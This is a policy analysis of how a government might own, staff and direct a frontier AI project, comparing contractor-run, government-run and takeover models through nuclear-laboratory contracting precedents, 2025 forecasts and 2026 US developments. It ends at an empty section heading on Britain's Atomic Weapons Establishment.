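# Ownership and management structures for a state-backed frontier AI project

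## What a state-backed frontier AI project is and what has to be decided

A state-backed frontier AI project is a single effort to build frontier AI in which a government decides when training starts and stops and obtains the finished model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build today. Developers train such a system by running many thousands of specialized chips over a vast body of data. This computation gradually sets the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Unlike a reactor or a rocket, weights can be copied like any other file, so a government can own the building, the chips and the power supply and still lose control of the model or find that its contractor also has a copy.

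The definition comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on a forecasting workshop, and requires the government both to control training and to possess the resulting model. Suppose the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and the president can halt it but never does. If the company then deploys its model as it likes, this isn't a project, because the government never obtains the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain military abilities wouldn't create a project either if officials stayed out of the training, because the government would have had no say over whether the model was created. The two arrangements together could qualify. A company can choose the training data, do the engineering and keep its own copy, as long as the government has the formal power to start and stop training and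 can use its copy as it sees fit.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a much more ambitious "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and tries to control AI development worldwide. Compared with a light-touch regime like today's, Barnett and Scher expect such a project to cut the risk of misuse, since one organization could apply safeguards and fewer outsiders would get the models. They also expect it to raise the risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, and they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high either way. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI, so they come to the idea as opponents. The workshop's definition is narrower and leaves the purpose open, so a government could meet it while training slowly or for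 entirely civilian ends.

### Four decisions behind the word "nationalization"

People who talk about nationalizing AI often mean different things. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to expropriate the companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies the same word to government shareholdings. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive was floating a 5% public stake in each leading company, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The workshop's participants used nationalization to mean that a training effort starts at a private laboratory and is finished at a government one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies, and recommends asking about custody, access,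 release authority and decision rights instead.

That advice seems right. For a government designing a project, the word covers four questions: who owns the assets (the computers, the weights and the data), who employs the staff and runs the work, which department directs it, and who may start, stop or release a model. A government can answer these in almost any combination. A 5% shareholding changes ownership slightly and leaves the other three answers unchanged. In mid-2026 the US government intervened in the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model by having access to it temporarily restricted, while Anthropic continued to own the model and employ the people who made it.

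Ownership determines what the state keeps if it falls out with the operator. The choice of employer determines pay and hiring rules, which matter because many of the people able to train a frontier model already have jobs at private companies. The department in charge brings its own habits of secrecy, and one participant in the workshop pointed out that military control might exclude foreign nationals, a substantial loss because many of them work at the leading laboratories. Different people can hold the authority to start a training run, stop it and release the model, so an engineer who can halt a run overnight may have no say over whether the model is released.

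American administrators already have three labels for publicly sponsored sites, and most proposals for a project borrow one of them:

- **Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO):** the state owns the site and equipment, and an outside organization employs the staff and runs the work. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, and a private partner operates it. Sixteen of the department's seventeen national laboratories work this way.
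- **Government-owned, government-operated (GOGO):** public employees run a publicly owned site, as the Navy's do at the Naval Research Laboratory.
- **Contractor-owned, contractor-operated (COCO):** a private organization owns and runs the site and works for the state under contract, as most commercial defense suppliers do.

| | Who owns the assets | Who employs the staff and runs the work | Which department directs it | Who may start, stop or release a model |
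|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOCO | Government | Outside organization under contract | The department that owns the site | The department, plus whatever powers the contract gives the operator |
| GOGO | Government | Government | The department that owns the site | Officials in the department's own chain of command |
| COCO | Private organization | The same private organization | The department that signs the contract, and only for the work it buys | The company, except where a contract or law gives officials the power |

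The labels determine only the columns on ownership and staff. GOCO facilities can be civilian, like the Energy Department's laboratories, or military, like most of the Army's active ammunition plants. The power to start, stop or release depends on the contract or statute. A COCO arrangement therefore counts as a project only if its contract gives officials control over training and requires the contractor to deliver the weights to them; otherwise the government is a large customer.

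The labels also date from an era of plants and machinery. Owning an explosives factory largely determined who could make explosives, but owning a data center determines much less about who can build or run the models, because the weights can be copied elsewhere and departing staff take much of their knowledge with them. Any of the three structures would need separate terms on who may hold copies of the weights and what happens to those copies when a contract ends.

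### Three tests, and how they can conflict

The structures differ on three criteria. Safety authority is the recognized power to halt, delay or forbid work on safety grounds and to have that decision hold. Accountability is the duty of those who run the project to answer to outsiders who can correct or remove them. Technical competence is the ability of the project and its overseers to understand and do the work as well as the best in the field.

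The Fable 5 episode suggests that a structure that does well on one of these may not do well on the others. According to The Cairo Review, the government believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, after Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. The government offered no evidence or specifics, and the full details remain classified or disputed.

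The release was restricted on safety grounds, which is the purpose of safety authority, but nobody had settled beforehand whose decision it was. The people who knew the model best thought the restriction was a mistake, and outsiders could not tell who was right. Both obvious fixes have drawbacks. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders judge the decision but might also spread the method of attack. Deferring to the company's engineers would bring in their expertise but would let the company overrule the safety decision.

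### What forecasters expected in 2025

The 2025 workshop examined how likely a project is and what form it might take. Its organizers had found no earlier forecast on the question that used a structured method. They brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for a three-hour online session. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. Participants wrote down private estimates, saw one another's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, debated, and estimated again, without having to reach a consensus.

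The organizers asked about an AI system they called AIR-10, which would make leading research teams working on algorithms progress ten times as fast. Participants assumed that AIR-10 would first be developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. Their central estimates averaged 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11 to 61%. The policy experts gave a higher estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%).

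The 34% is conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the United States by 2035, so the overall chance of a successful American project is lower. The interval is unusual in that each participant gave a range they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster, meaning one who had all the information anyone could gather and interpreted it perfectly.

Participants then divided the 34% among five forms:

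| Form of project | Average estimate | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, public or private, under government coordination |
| Single contractor | 9% | One private laboratory that agrees to a contract |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory from start to finish |
| Nationalized company | 4% | One private laboratory, then a government laboratory that completes the work |
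| Legal compulsion | 3% | One private laboratory under legal orders |

These categories don't exactly match GOCO, GOGO and COCO. "Government laboratory" covers both the contractor-run Livermore and the government-run Naval Research Laboratory, so the forecast doesn't help in choosing between a contractor and public employees as operator. "Consortium" covers any mixture of owners, and two participants gave that breadth as a reason for its high score. Four others gave a more substantial reason, that the government would rather draw on expertise from all the companies than pick a winner among them. Four participants marked down the government laboratory because such laboratories are far behind industry in computing and especially in talent.

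Participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if a government-led project builds AIR-10. Multiplying that by the 34% chance that a government-led project builds it gives roughly 16% for a military or intelligence project and 18% for a civilian one. Policy experts again gave a higher estimate (53%) than forecasters (40%). Four participants argued that national security would be the main reason to have a project, so a security agency would naturally house it. On the other side, one noted that the Energy Department has more high-performance computing than the Defense Department and more experience with certain partnerships with private operators.

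The historical data covered 35 past American innovations in five overlapping groups. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of US GDP), 63% of ambitious science and engineering technologies, 57% of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies, and 23% of past AI developments. People who see frontier AI as a megaproject will therefore expect the government to lead it, while those who see it as another AI development will expect a company to. A simple model that weighted all five groups equally gave 59%, with an interval of 21 to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, most of them only slightly. One participant pointed out that none of the 35 cases involved nationalization.

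*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* acknowledges that eleven people are too few to pin down a probability like this one. The organizers found candidates partly through their own professional networks, and 11 of the 26 they invited came. Participants hardly changed their estimates after discussion, and the initial estimates account for about 90% of the variation in the final ones. The evidence that methods of this kind work over such long periods comes from two studies. The ranking of the forms is probably more reliable than the percentages, since participants ranked them similarly even where they disagreed a lot about the overall odds. These participants, who knew the field in 2025, thought that a government wanting a project would be more likely to coordinate or hire companies than to seize or compel them. That finding is modest, but it bears on which structures deserve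 the most attention.

The forecast also predates the events of 2026, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Fable 5 restriction and a June executive order that set up a voluntary route for companies to give the government access to models before release. One argument for a low estimate in 2025, that AIR-10 might not get the government's attention, looks weaker now. But three participants had also expected the government to acquire a system after a company had built it, and the events of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well. These events made heavy government involvement look more likely, but it's much less clear that they made a project in the strict sense look more likely.

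### The position in December 2026

Private companies build today's frontier models, and no Western government owns or runs a frontier project. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that soft nationalization had already begun, meaning that government control was growing through contracts, rules and access rights without ownership. The newest American commitments remain voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with a White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Energy Department's Genesis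 Mission as a program of AI for science, which is a different aim from building a frontier model. The closest to an exception is in Europe, where seven countries have just launched a non-profit laboratory, EFAI, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). It is to work on frontier models, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start. EFAI will count as a state-backed frontier project only if the governments behind it get control over training and a copy of the weights, and paying for computers doesn't by itself give them either.

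## The case for government ownership with a contractor in charge of operations

Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) is the structure the US government knows best for expensive and dangerous research. Forecasters in 2025 nevertheless thought a government laboratory was an unlikely home for a project, partly because it would lack AI talent. Supporters of GOCO would answer that the contract brings in that talent, because the state sets the mission but an operator with its own scientific reputation does the hiring.

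The operator's staff aren't federal employees, so it can recruit them without civil service procedures and pay them outside the federal salary scale. A respected operator can also attract people who would never apply to a government department, and it can more easily tell officials that an idea they favor won't work than a civil servant can. Federal policy on FFRDCs, the long-term research centers that outside organizations run for a government sponsor, rests on this reasoning. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires the centers to work "with objectivity and independence" and encourages long relationships between them and the government because continuity attracts good people.

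The best argument for GOCO is probably that the government can dismiss the operator and keep the laboratory. When Triad National Security took over Los Alamos in 2018, the plutonium facility, the computers and most of the staff stayed in place. If a company owns the data center, a government that stops working with the company has to build or find another facility.

### Wartime origins

In 1940 the government's own arsenals could have produced only about 5% of the munitions that planners expected to need in a global war. The War Department therefore paid for new plants and kept ownership of them, while manufacturers supplied the managers and workers. At the wartime peak, 77 ammunition plants operated this way.

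The Manhattan Project extended the method to research. The Army had planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform, but several of the physicists Robert Oppenheimer most wanted to recruit refused, so the University of California employed the scientists instead. The university's name helped with hiring, but it supervised very little of the science. The university official who negotiated the contract didn't know that the laboratory was designing a bomb.

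DuPont was reluctant to build and run the reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium. Its executives had doubts about the process and worried about the hazards, and Senate hearings in the 1930s had made the company look like a war profiteer. It agreed to do the work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government covered its losses and took the patents. DuPont wanted to leave once the war ended, and General Electric replaced it in 1946. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, by contrast, took ordinary fees for running uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

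In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to take over Sandia, the laboratory that engineered bomb designs into usable weapons. AT&T ran it until 1993 without profit or fee. But AT&T had other reasons to want goodwill in Washington, since a few months before Truman's request the Justice Department had sued to separate it from Western Electric, the manufacturing arm that would operate Sandia.

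A nominal fee protects an operator from accusations of profiteering, but it does not remove the operator's other interests. An AI company that ran a project for a dollar would still gain knowledge, influence with officials and perhaps gentler treatment from regulators. In some ways the government would find a paid operator easier to deal with, because it could withhold the fee.

### How a management and operating contract works

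These deals now take the form of management and operating (M&O) contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Management and Operating Contracts* (2026), the head of the agency has to authorize each one in writing and can't delegate the decision. The contractor may not determine basic government policy, supervise government employees or exercise regulatory powers. Before signing, contracting officers are supposed to take "extraordinary steps" to check the bidder's technical ability and conflicts of interest.

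Under the contracting rules, the department normally chooses the operator by competition, but according to those same rules, the government often has little ability to open the work to bids or replace a contractor. Few organizations can run a weapons laboratory, and changing operators disrupts the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos for more than sixty years before the department invited competing bids.

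The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *Award, renewal, and extension* limits a contract's first term to five years. The government alone can then exercise options to extend the contract, up to a total of ten years. Extending it further without competition requires a legal justification and the agency head's approval. Officials must also review each contract at least every five years to assess whether another operator would do the work better or more cheaply.

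While the contract runs, the government reimburses the operator's allowable costs, including wages. The operator contributes management and very little capital, so in a bad year it loses fee and reputation but rarely much of its own money. Part of its earnings is an award fee based on the government's yearly rating. Officials publish the criteria in advance and grade the operator on each goal at the end of the year. For Los Alamos, the criteria are in the *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024) from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department in charge of nuclear weapons. "Excellent" earns 91 to 100% of the fee attached to a goal, "Very Good" 76 to 90%, "Good" 51 to 75%, and "Satisfactory" no more than half.

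The government also protects the operator from ruinous liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it pays the public's claims, up to a legal limit, if a nuclear accident arises from the operator's work. Regulators can still fine the operator for breaking safety rules.

In exchange, officials get more say than an ordinary customer would. Under the M&O rules, they are to secure broad and continuing rights to take part in technical and managerial decisions, and are expected to work closely with the contractor on safety, security and cost. These rights matter most for the definition of a project because they could give officials the power to start or stop a training run.

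Under the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024), the laboratory contract usually also serves as the FFRDC agreement. An FFRDC may see sensitive government information and other companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor couldn't. It must therefore stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The government also doesn't intend it to use this access to compete with private business.

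### What Los Alamos earned in 2025

The figures for Los Alamos show how much money these incentives involve. The laboratory spends roughly $5 billion a year. Its operator, Triad, is a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research nonprofit Battelle. According to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), Triad earned 89% of its award fee for the year to September 2025, with an overall rating of "Very Good". Four of its six goals worked out as follows:

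| Goal | Fee at stake | Share earned | Fee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | 90% | $1.00 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | 93% | $0.20 million |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | 98% | $0.06 million |
| Mission enablement (includes nuclear safety and waste) | $4.27 million | 85% | $0.64 million |

The amounts at stake are in the proportions 35, 10, 10 and 15. If those are percentages of the whole, the award fee was about $28.5 million, a little over half a percent of the laboratory's spending, and Triad earned about $25 million of the fee.

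NNSA didn't assign a separate dollar amount to safety. Under mission enablement, it criticized the technical quality of one set of safety documents and the screening of proposed changes to nuclear facilities, but it also marked Triad down for slow environmental paperwork. The $640,000 is therefore the most that those failings together could have cost Triad under that goal. NNSA recorded violations of operating procedure at the plutonium facility under the nuclear weapons goal, where Triad also earned credit for delivering a bomb core almost three months early. Good production can make up for poor operating discipline when both count toward the same grade.

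NNSA praised the group that guards against accidental chain reactions for a new process that improved decisions and "reduced unnecessary work stoppages". The process may well be a real improvement, but rewarding fewer stoppages would be risky in a frontier AI project that copied this system. The sponsor would have to reliably tell unnecessary stoppages from necessary ones, and officials would often depend on the operator to make that distinction.

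The grades also barely distinguish one operator from another. In Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, seven weapons contractors earned between 89 and 92% of their possible fees. Lawrence Livermore's operator received about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us*, by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs. Operators seem to lose more of the fee when it is tied to defined milestones. Exchange Monitor reported that Savannah River's operator earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in such incentives.

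Serious failures cost the contractor far more. The department can cut the fee after a major safety or security failure, and it withheld about nine-tenths of the previous Los Alamos operator's fee for 2014 after a drum of the laboratory's waste burst at an underground repository. That operator then lost the contract eight years before it would have reached its maximum term, as reported in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA*. Penalties that are heavy for disasters but light for ordinary carelessness are a poor fit for AI, because the government would want to correct the carelessness before it led to a disaster.

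### Writing the same contract for frontier AI

Most of the clauses would carry over to a frontier AI project, but several would need rewriting.

The M&O rules deal mainly with facilities and don't settle who would own the weights and the code. The Energy Department's standard data terms generally give the government ownership of software that an operator first produces under the contract. They also generally let the operator use the data it produces for its own purposes, unless another clause forbids it. That is harmless for a physics paper, but it could leave the operator with a working copy of the model weights, the project's main product.

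Ownership of the code is harder to settle, because an AI company would arrive with training software it had already written and would expect to keep. Its engineers would then keep improving that software, perhaps for the project and the company's own models at once, until nobody could say which parts belonged to whom. A workable contract would list what the state owns: the final weights, the copies saved during training, the data prepared for the run and the code written for it. It would also include a permanent license to the operator's older code, because otherwise a replacement operator couldn't run the system. Finally, it would have to restrict distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first, since a company could use it to reproduce much of the model's ability without copying the weights.

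Formally, the operator could sell rival products if it kept the project separate from its other business. An industrial firm may run a federally funded research and development center as an autonomous organization or an identifiable separate unit, and management and operating work has to be "wholly or at least substantially separate" from the contractor's other business. Honeywell runs Sandia through a subsidiary, but neither Honeywell nor AT&T, an earlier operator, sold nuclear warheads to anyone else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell products very close to what a project would build. A subsidiary can have its own accounts and building, but a researcher who learns on the project that a training method works will still know it after returning to the parent company.

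The FFRDC's privileged access makes the conflict of interest worse. Suppose Google ran the project and the government wanted Anthropic to contribute its safety research. Anthropic would be handing its methods to a competitor, and a promise to keep the project separate from Google's other work might not reassure it. A university or nonprofit operator would avoid the conflict but would lack recent experience of training frontier models. A new company, with staff on loan from several laboratories and no single firm in control, looks like the best compromise. It would also resemble the consortium that the 2025 forecasters thought most likely. The loaned staff would eventually return to their laboratories, so the contract would need to limit what they could work on afterwards, which would make them harder to recruit.

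Pay is a weaker argument for GOCO than its defenders suggest. Federal law caps how much of an employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government at well under a million dollars a year, although agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A project that wanted leading AI researchers would need those exceptions or an operator willing to pay the difference. The award fee would also give a large AI company little incentive to perform well, because $25 million is a small sum for such a company. Access to the government's computers would probably matter more to it than the fee, so the government would have to rely mainly on the threat of ending the contract to influence its performance.

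The Price-Anderson Act's indemnity covers nuclear accidents, so it would not apply if someone used a stolen model to attack a power grid. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets some agencies indemnify defense contractors against unusually hazardous risks, and a project could try to use it. Defining the accident would be hard because, unlike a release of radiation, which has a place and a date, a leaked model could cause harm years later through copies that nobody can trace. If the operator also sold a similar model commercially, the government would have to prove which model had done the damage or end up insuring the company's ordinary business. A broad indemnity would also weaken the operator's reasons to guard the weights, so it would make sense to pair it with fines for poor security, as nuclear law pairs indemnity with penalties for safety violations.

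An advantage of this structure is that contractors are banned from determining basic government policy. Officials would have to decide for themselves whether to release a model that could help people break into computer systems, because that is a policy decision by any ordinary reading. The operator's engineers could still have the power to halt a training run that looked unsafe.

### The Genesis Mission

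The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a test of this model. President Trump established it by executive order in November 2025, and the Energy Department leads it, largely through its contractor-run laboratories. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects across 369 institutions and 20 federal agencies taking part in the first year. One project is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day.

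Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Dividing that by 297 would give a misleading average, because the main call for projects offered $293 million. Companies have mostly contributed products. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy put the total at $2.5 billion by late November.

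Genesis mostly uses advanced models that companies build. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a participant, describe combining "frontier industry capability" with the department's expertise. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a deal in which the startup Reflection AI supplies models that the department can adapt to its data, and Reflection can use the department's computers for Genesis research. This approach gives the laboratories useful tools but gives officials no say over how OpenAI or Google trains its next model.

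The open models initiative comes closer. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute to a family of scientific models with openly published weights. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is to work on tasks such as modernizing old scientific code and running simulations. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives three reasons for wanting the weights: a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on a company's online service. The same reasons would apply to a frontier project.

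The division of labor is nearly the reverse of GOCO, though. The startup Arcee has secured the computing power and will handle the training, according to its *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). The department runs the process that selects outside data, and its scientists will judge the results. The government will get the weights, but so will everyone else, and choosing data falls far short of the formal power to start and stop the run. The model's purpose is also narrower than a frontier system's. The department calls Genesis a science platform, whose stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

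*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a Hamiltonian Journal essay by recent graduate Benson Pham, proposes adding a national consortium to Genesis to speed the development of AI that matches people across most tasks. Pham argues that Genesis has no mechanism for bringing in the private sector's strengths. That seems overstated, given the companies' contributions and Wilkinson's finding that companies were the largest group among the first 278 awards. The consortium would be very different from GOCO, because private members would hold a majority on its board and it couldn't develop proprietary models of its own. It would finance and coordinate the companies, which would still own what they built.

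To turn Genesis into a frontier project, the department would have to commission a training run at the scale of the leading companies, reserve the power to halt it and keep control of the weights. The laboratories already have the legal form for this, but $2.5 billion in tools and credits from other companies doesn't give them a team that can train a frontier model.

### Whether nuclear precedents mislead

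Nearly all of this evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which makes it weaker if AI isn't much like them. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Policymakers do use these analogies. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended an AI program like the Manhattan Project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

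Gibbons points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a national leader orders its use, whereas an AI model does damage after a company releases it to the public and some of its many users use it maliciously. The public release of a general-purpose capability has no nuclear equivalent. On that view, a laboratory that made one product for one customer is a poor guide to running a project whose product has millions of potential users.

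A defender of GOCO can reply that the arrangement isn't specific to nuclear weapons. The War Department used it for ammunition before the Manhattan Project, and Stanford University runs a particle accelerator laboratory for the Energy Department on similar terms today. It helps when the state wants to own a capability but can't hire the people to run it, and that problem is at least as severe in AI as it was in 1942.

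I think the nuclear record is decent evidence on how to staff and manage a large laboratory through a contractor, but weak evidence that owning the laboratory would keep its product contained. After the war the US government kept title to all fissile material, which anyone would need to make a bomb. DuPont also had no commercial market for plutonium, and so no commercial reason to keep any. These two conditions made ownership a strong form of control, and frontier AI meets neither.

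Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The heads of AI companies now decide when to release their models, much as an American president alone can order a nuclear launch. A GOCO contract would move the release decision from a chief executive to the government, but the M&O rules would not stop the government from giving that decision to a single official.

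## The case for direct government ownership and operation

Under a contractor model, the government can own the computers and the model weights but still depend on another organization's employees to use them. Supporters of direct operation want the state to employ those people. They think that shareholders shouldn't profit from such a dangerous technology, and that officials can't properly direct people who work for somebody else.

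### What supporters hope to gain

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs shouldn't control it. Much of this case rests on distrust of the owners. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman complained that outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, because they can't see inside the laboratories. Public ownership would help only if the public laboratory were more open than a private one, and a project that officials treat as a weapon probably wouldn't be.

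Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. He reads these thresholds as permission for any smaller harm. That seems unfair, since limiting one government power doesn't make lesser harms lawful. But his complaint has some force as an objection to corporate influence, because a company is helping to write the rules for its own product.

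The argument about profit is stronger when applied to everyday incentives. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists. They argue that commercial pressure leads to poor security at companies and encourages them to treat control of their models as a product feature. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company expected only mild punishment for bad security, whereas it would lose its position in the race if it fell behind. A public laboratory wouldn't lose customers by delaying a model, but it would still have reasons to hurry, since politicians want results before elections and military planners want them before a rival has them.

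Direct operation would also shorten the line of command. During the Fable 5 dispute, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision together, according to The Cairo Review. In a government laboratory, the director would answer to a department head, who would answer to the president, and nobody could hold up an order by disputing a contract. This would let the government stop a dangerous training run more quickly, but also restart it just as quickly.

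Harris and Harris give the most detailed version of the security argument. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. American agencies can't freely spy on American companies, so Chinese officials may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than American officials do. Some companies reportedly filter what they tell the government. If the researchers were public employees, officials could vet them, monitor their networks and see the work for themselves.

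Government laboratories have leaked too. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency. This is perhaps the closer comparison, because the tools, like model weights, were files that anyone could copy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to stop theft by capable states without government assistance. But agencies could give that assistance to a private laboratory without the state owning its weights.

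Harris and Harris consider nationalizing the companies outright and hiring them under contract, but they settle on a public-private partnership, most likely under the Energy Department, rather than a project run by the government. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. As one option, the Energy Department could sponsor a group of federally funded research centers to oversee the project. Their evidence supports much more state involvement, but it counts against the form Ackerman wants.

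### Four forms of public operation

The simplest form is a laboratory inside an existing department, like the Naval Research Laboratory. The department could start with its current powers and whatever money Congress gave it. But the laboratory would have to follow the department's hiring and purchasing rules, and the main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Agencies can make exceptions for some scientists, but a frontier AI project would need exceptions for most of its technical staff.

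Congress could instead create a new agency and write better rules for it, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and NASA in 1958. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, and NASA absorbed an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees. But the government has no comparable team for training frontier models, so a new AI agency would have to recruit one while the companies kept developing theirs.

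A government corporation is a public body with its own legal identity, budget and management. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which has sold electricity since the 1930s, hires outside the civil service and has paid its chief executive around $10 million a year. A government corporation could sell access to one AI model to pay for the next, but it would then acquire some of the commercial motives that supporters of public ownership want to remove. Federal law requires Congress to authorize any such corporation.

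The last option is to take over a company. It is legally the hardest, but it is the only one that starts with a working team, a finished model and the software to train another.

### Taking over an American company

Most discussions of a takeover begin with the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require a company to accept defense contracts and fill them before its other orders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might use these powers to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalization without any change of ownership. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but the plan's feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or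 the courts.

The Defense Production Act doesn't let the president take ownership of a company. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to make researchers keep working. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can also reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A company that sells access to its models but never sells the weights could argue that this rule lets it refuse an order for the weights.

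President Truman tested whether a president could seize companies without a statute in April 1952, when he ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the president needed authority from the Constitution or from Congress, and that Truman had neither. Two laws allowed some seizures at the time, including the Defense Production Act, but the government hadn't followed their procedures and called one of them too cumbersome for the emergency.

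Later courts have relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought that presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's will. Lawyers for an AI company would point out that Congress once granted a requisition power and then let it expire. The president's lawyers could reply that Congress has never considered seizing an AI laboratory, and that the danger is greater than a steel shortage. The president's lawyers would have the harder case, because the justices ruled against Truman even though the country was at war.

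A 1948 conscription law still gives the president a narrower power to take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses a priority order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose model with millions of civilian users does not fit that description well.

Even a lawful takeover would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, normally its market value at the time. The Supreme Court has applied this to businesses the government seized only temporarily. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets can be property, so an AI company could claim payment for its weights and training methods as well as its buildings. Investors already valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in late 2025. The government would then have to keep paying for new computers.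 Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They expect a national project to cost significantly more than that each year.

A financial crash would lower the price of buying an AI company. Congress created the freight railroad Conrail in the 1970s out of bankrupt companies, whose owners had much less to sell. But waiting for an AI company to fail would be a risky security policy, since its researchers and perhaps its weights might be gone before the government stepped in.

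A takeover would therefore almost certainly need legislation to survive in court. Congress would have to authorize and fund the purchase, create a body to hold the company, and set its rules on pay and contracting. The Cairo Review also raises unresolved questions about liability, intellectual property and antitrust, and expresses doubt that anyone could settle them quickly. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review describes the phrase as a sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy. The draft shows that at least one senator wants the option discussed, but as a draft it gives the president no power to act.

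### Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

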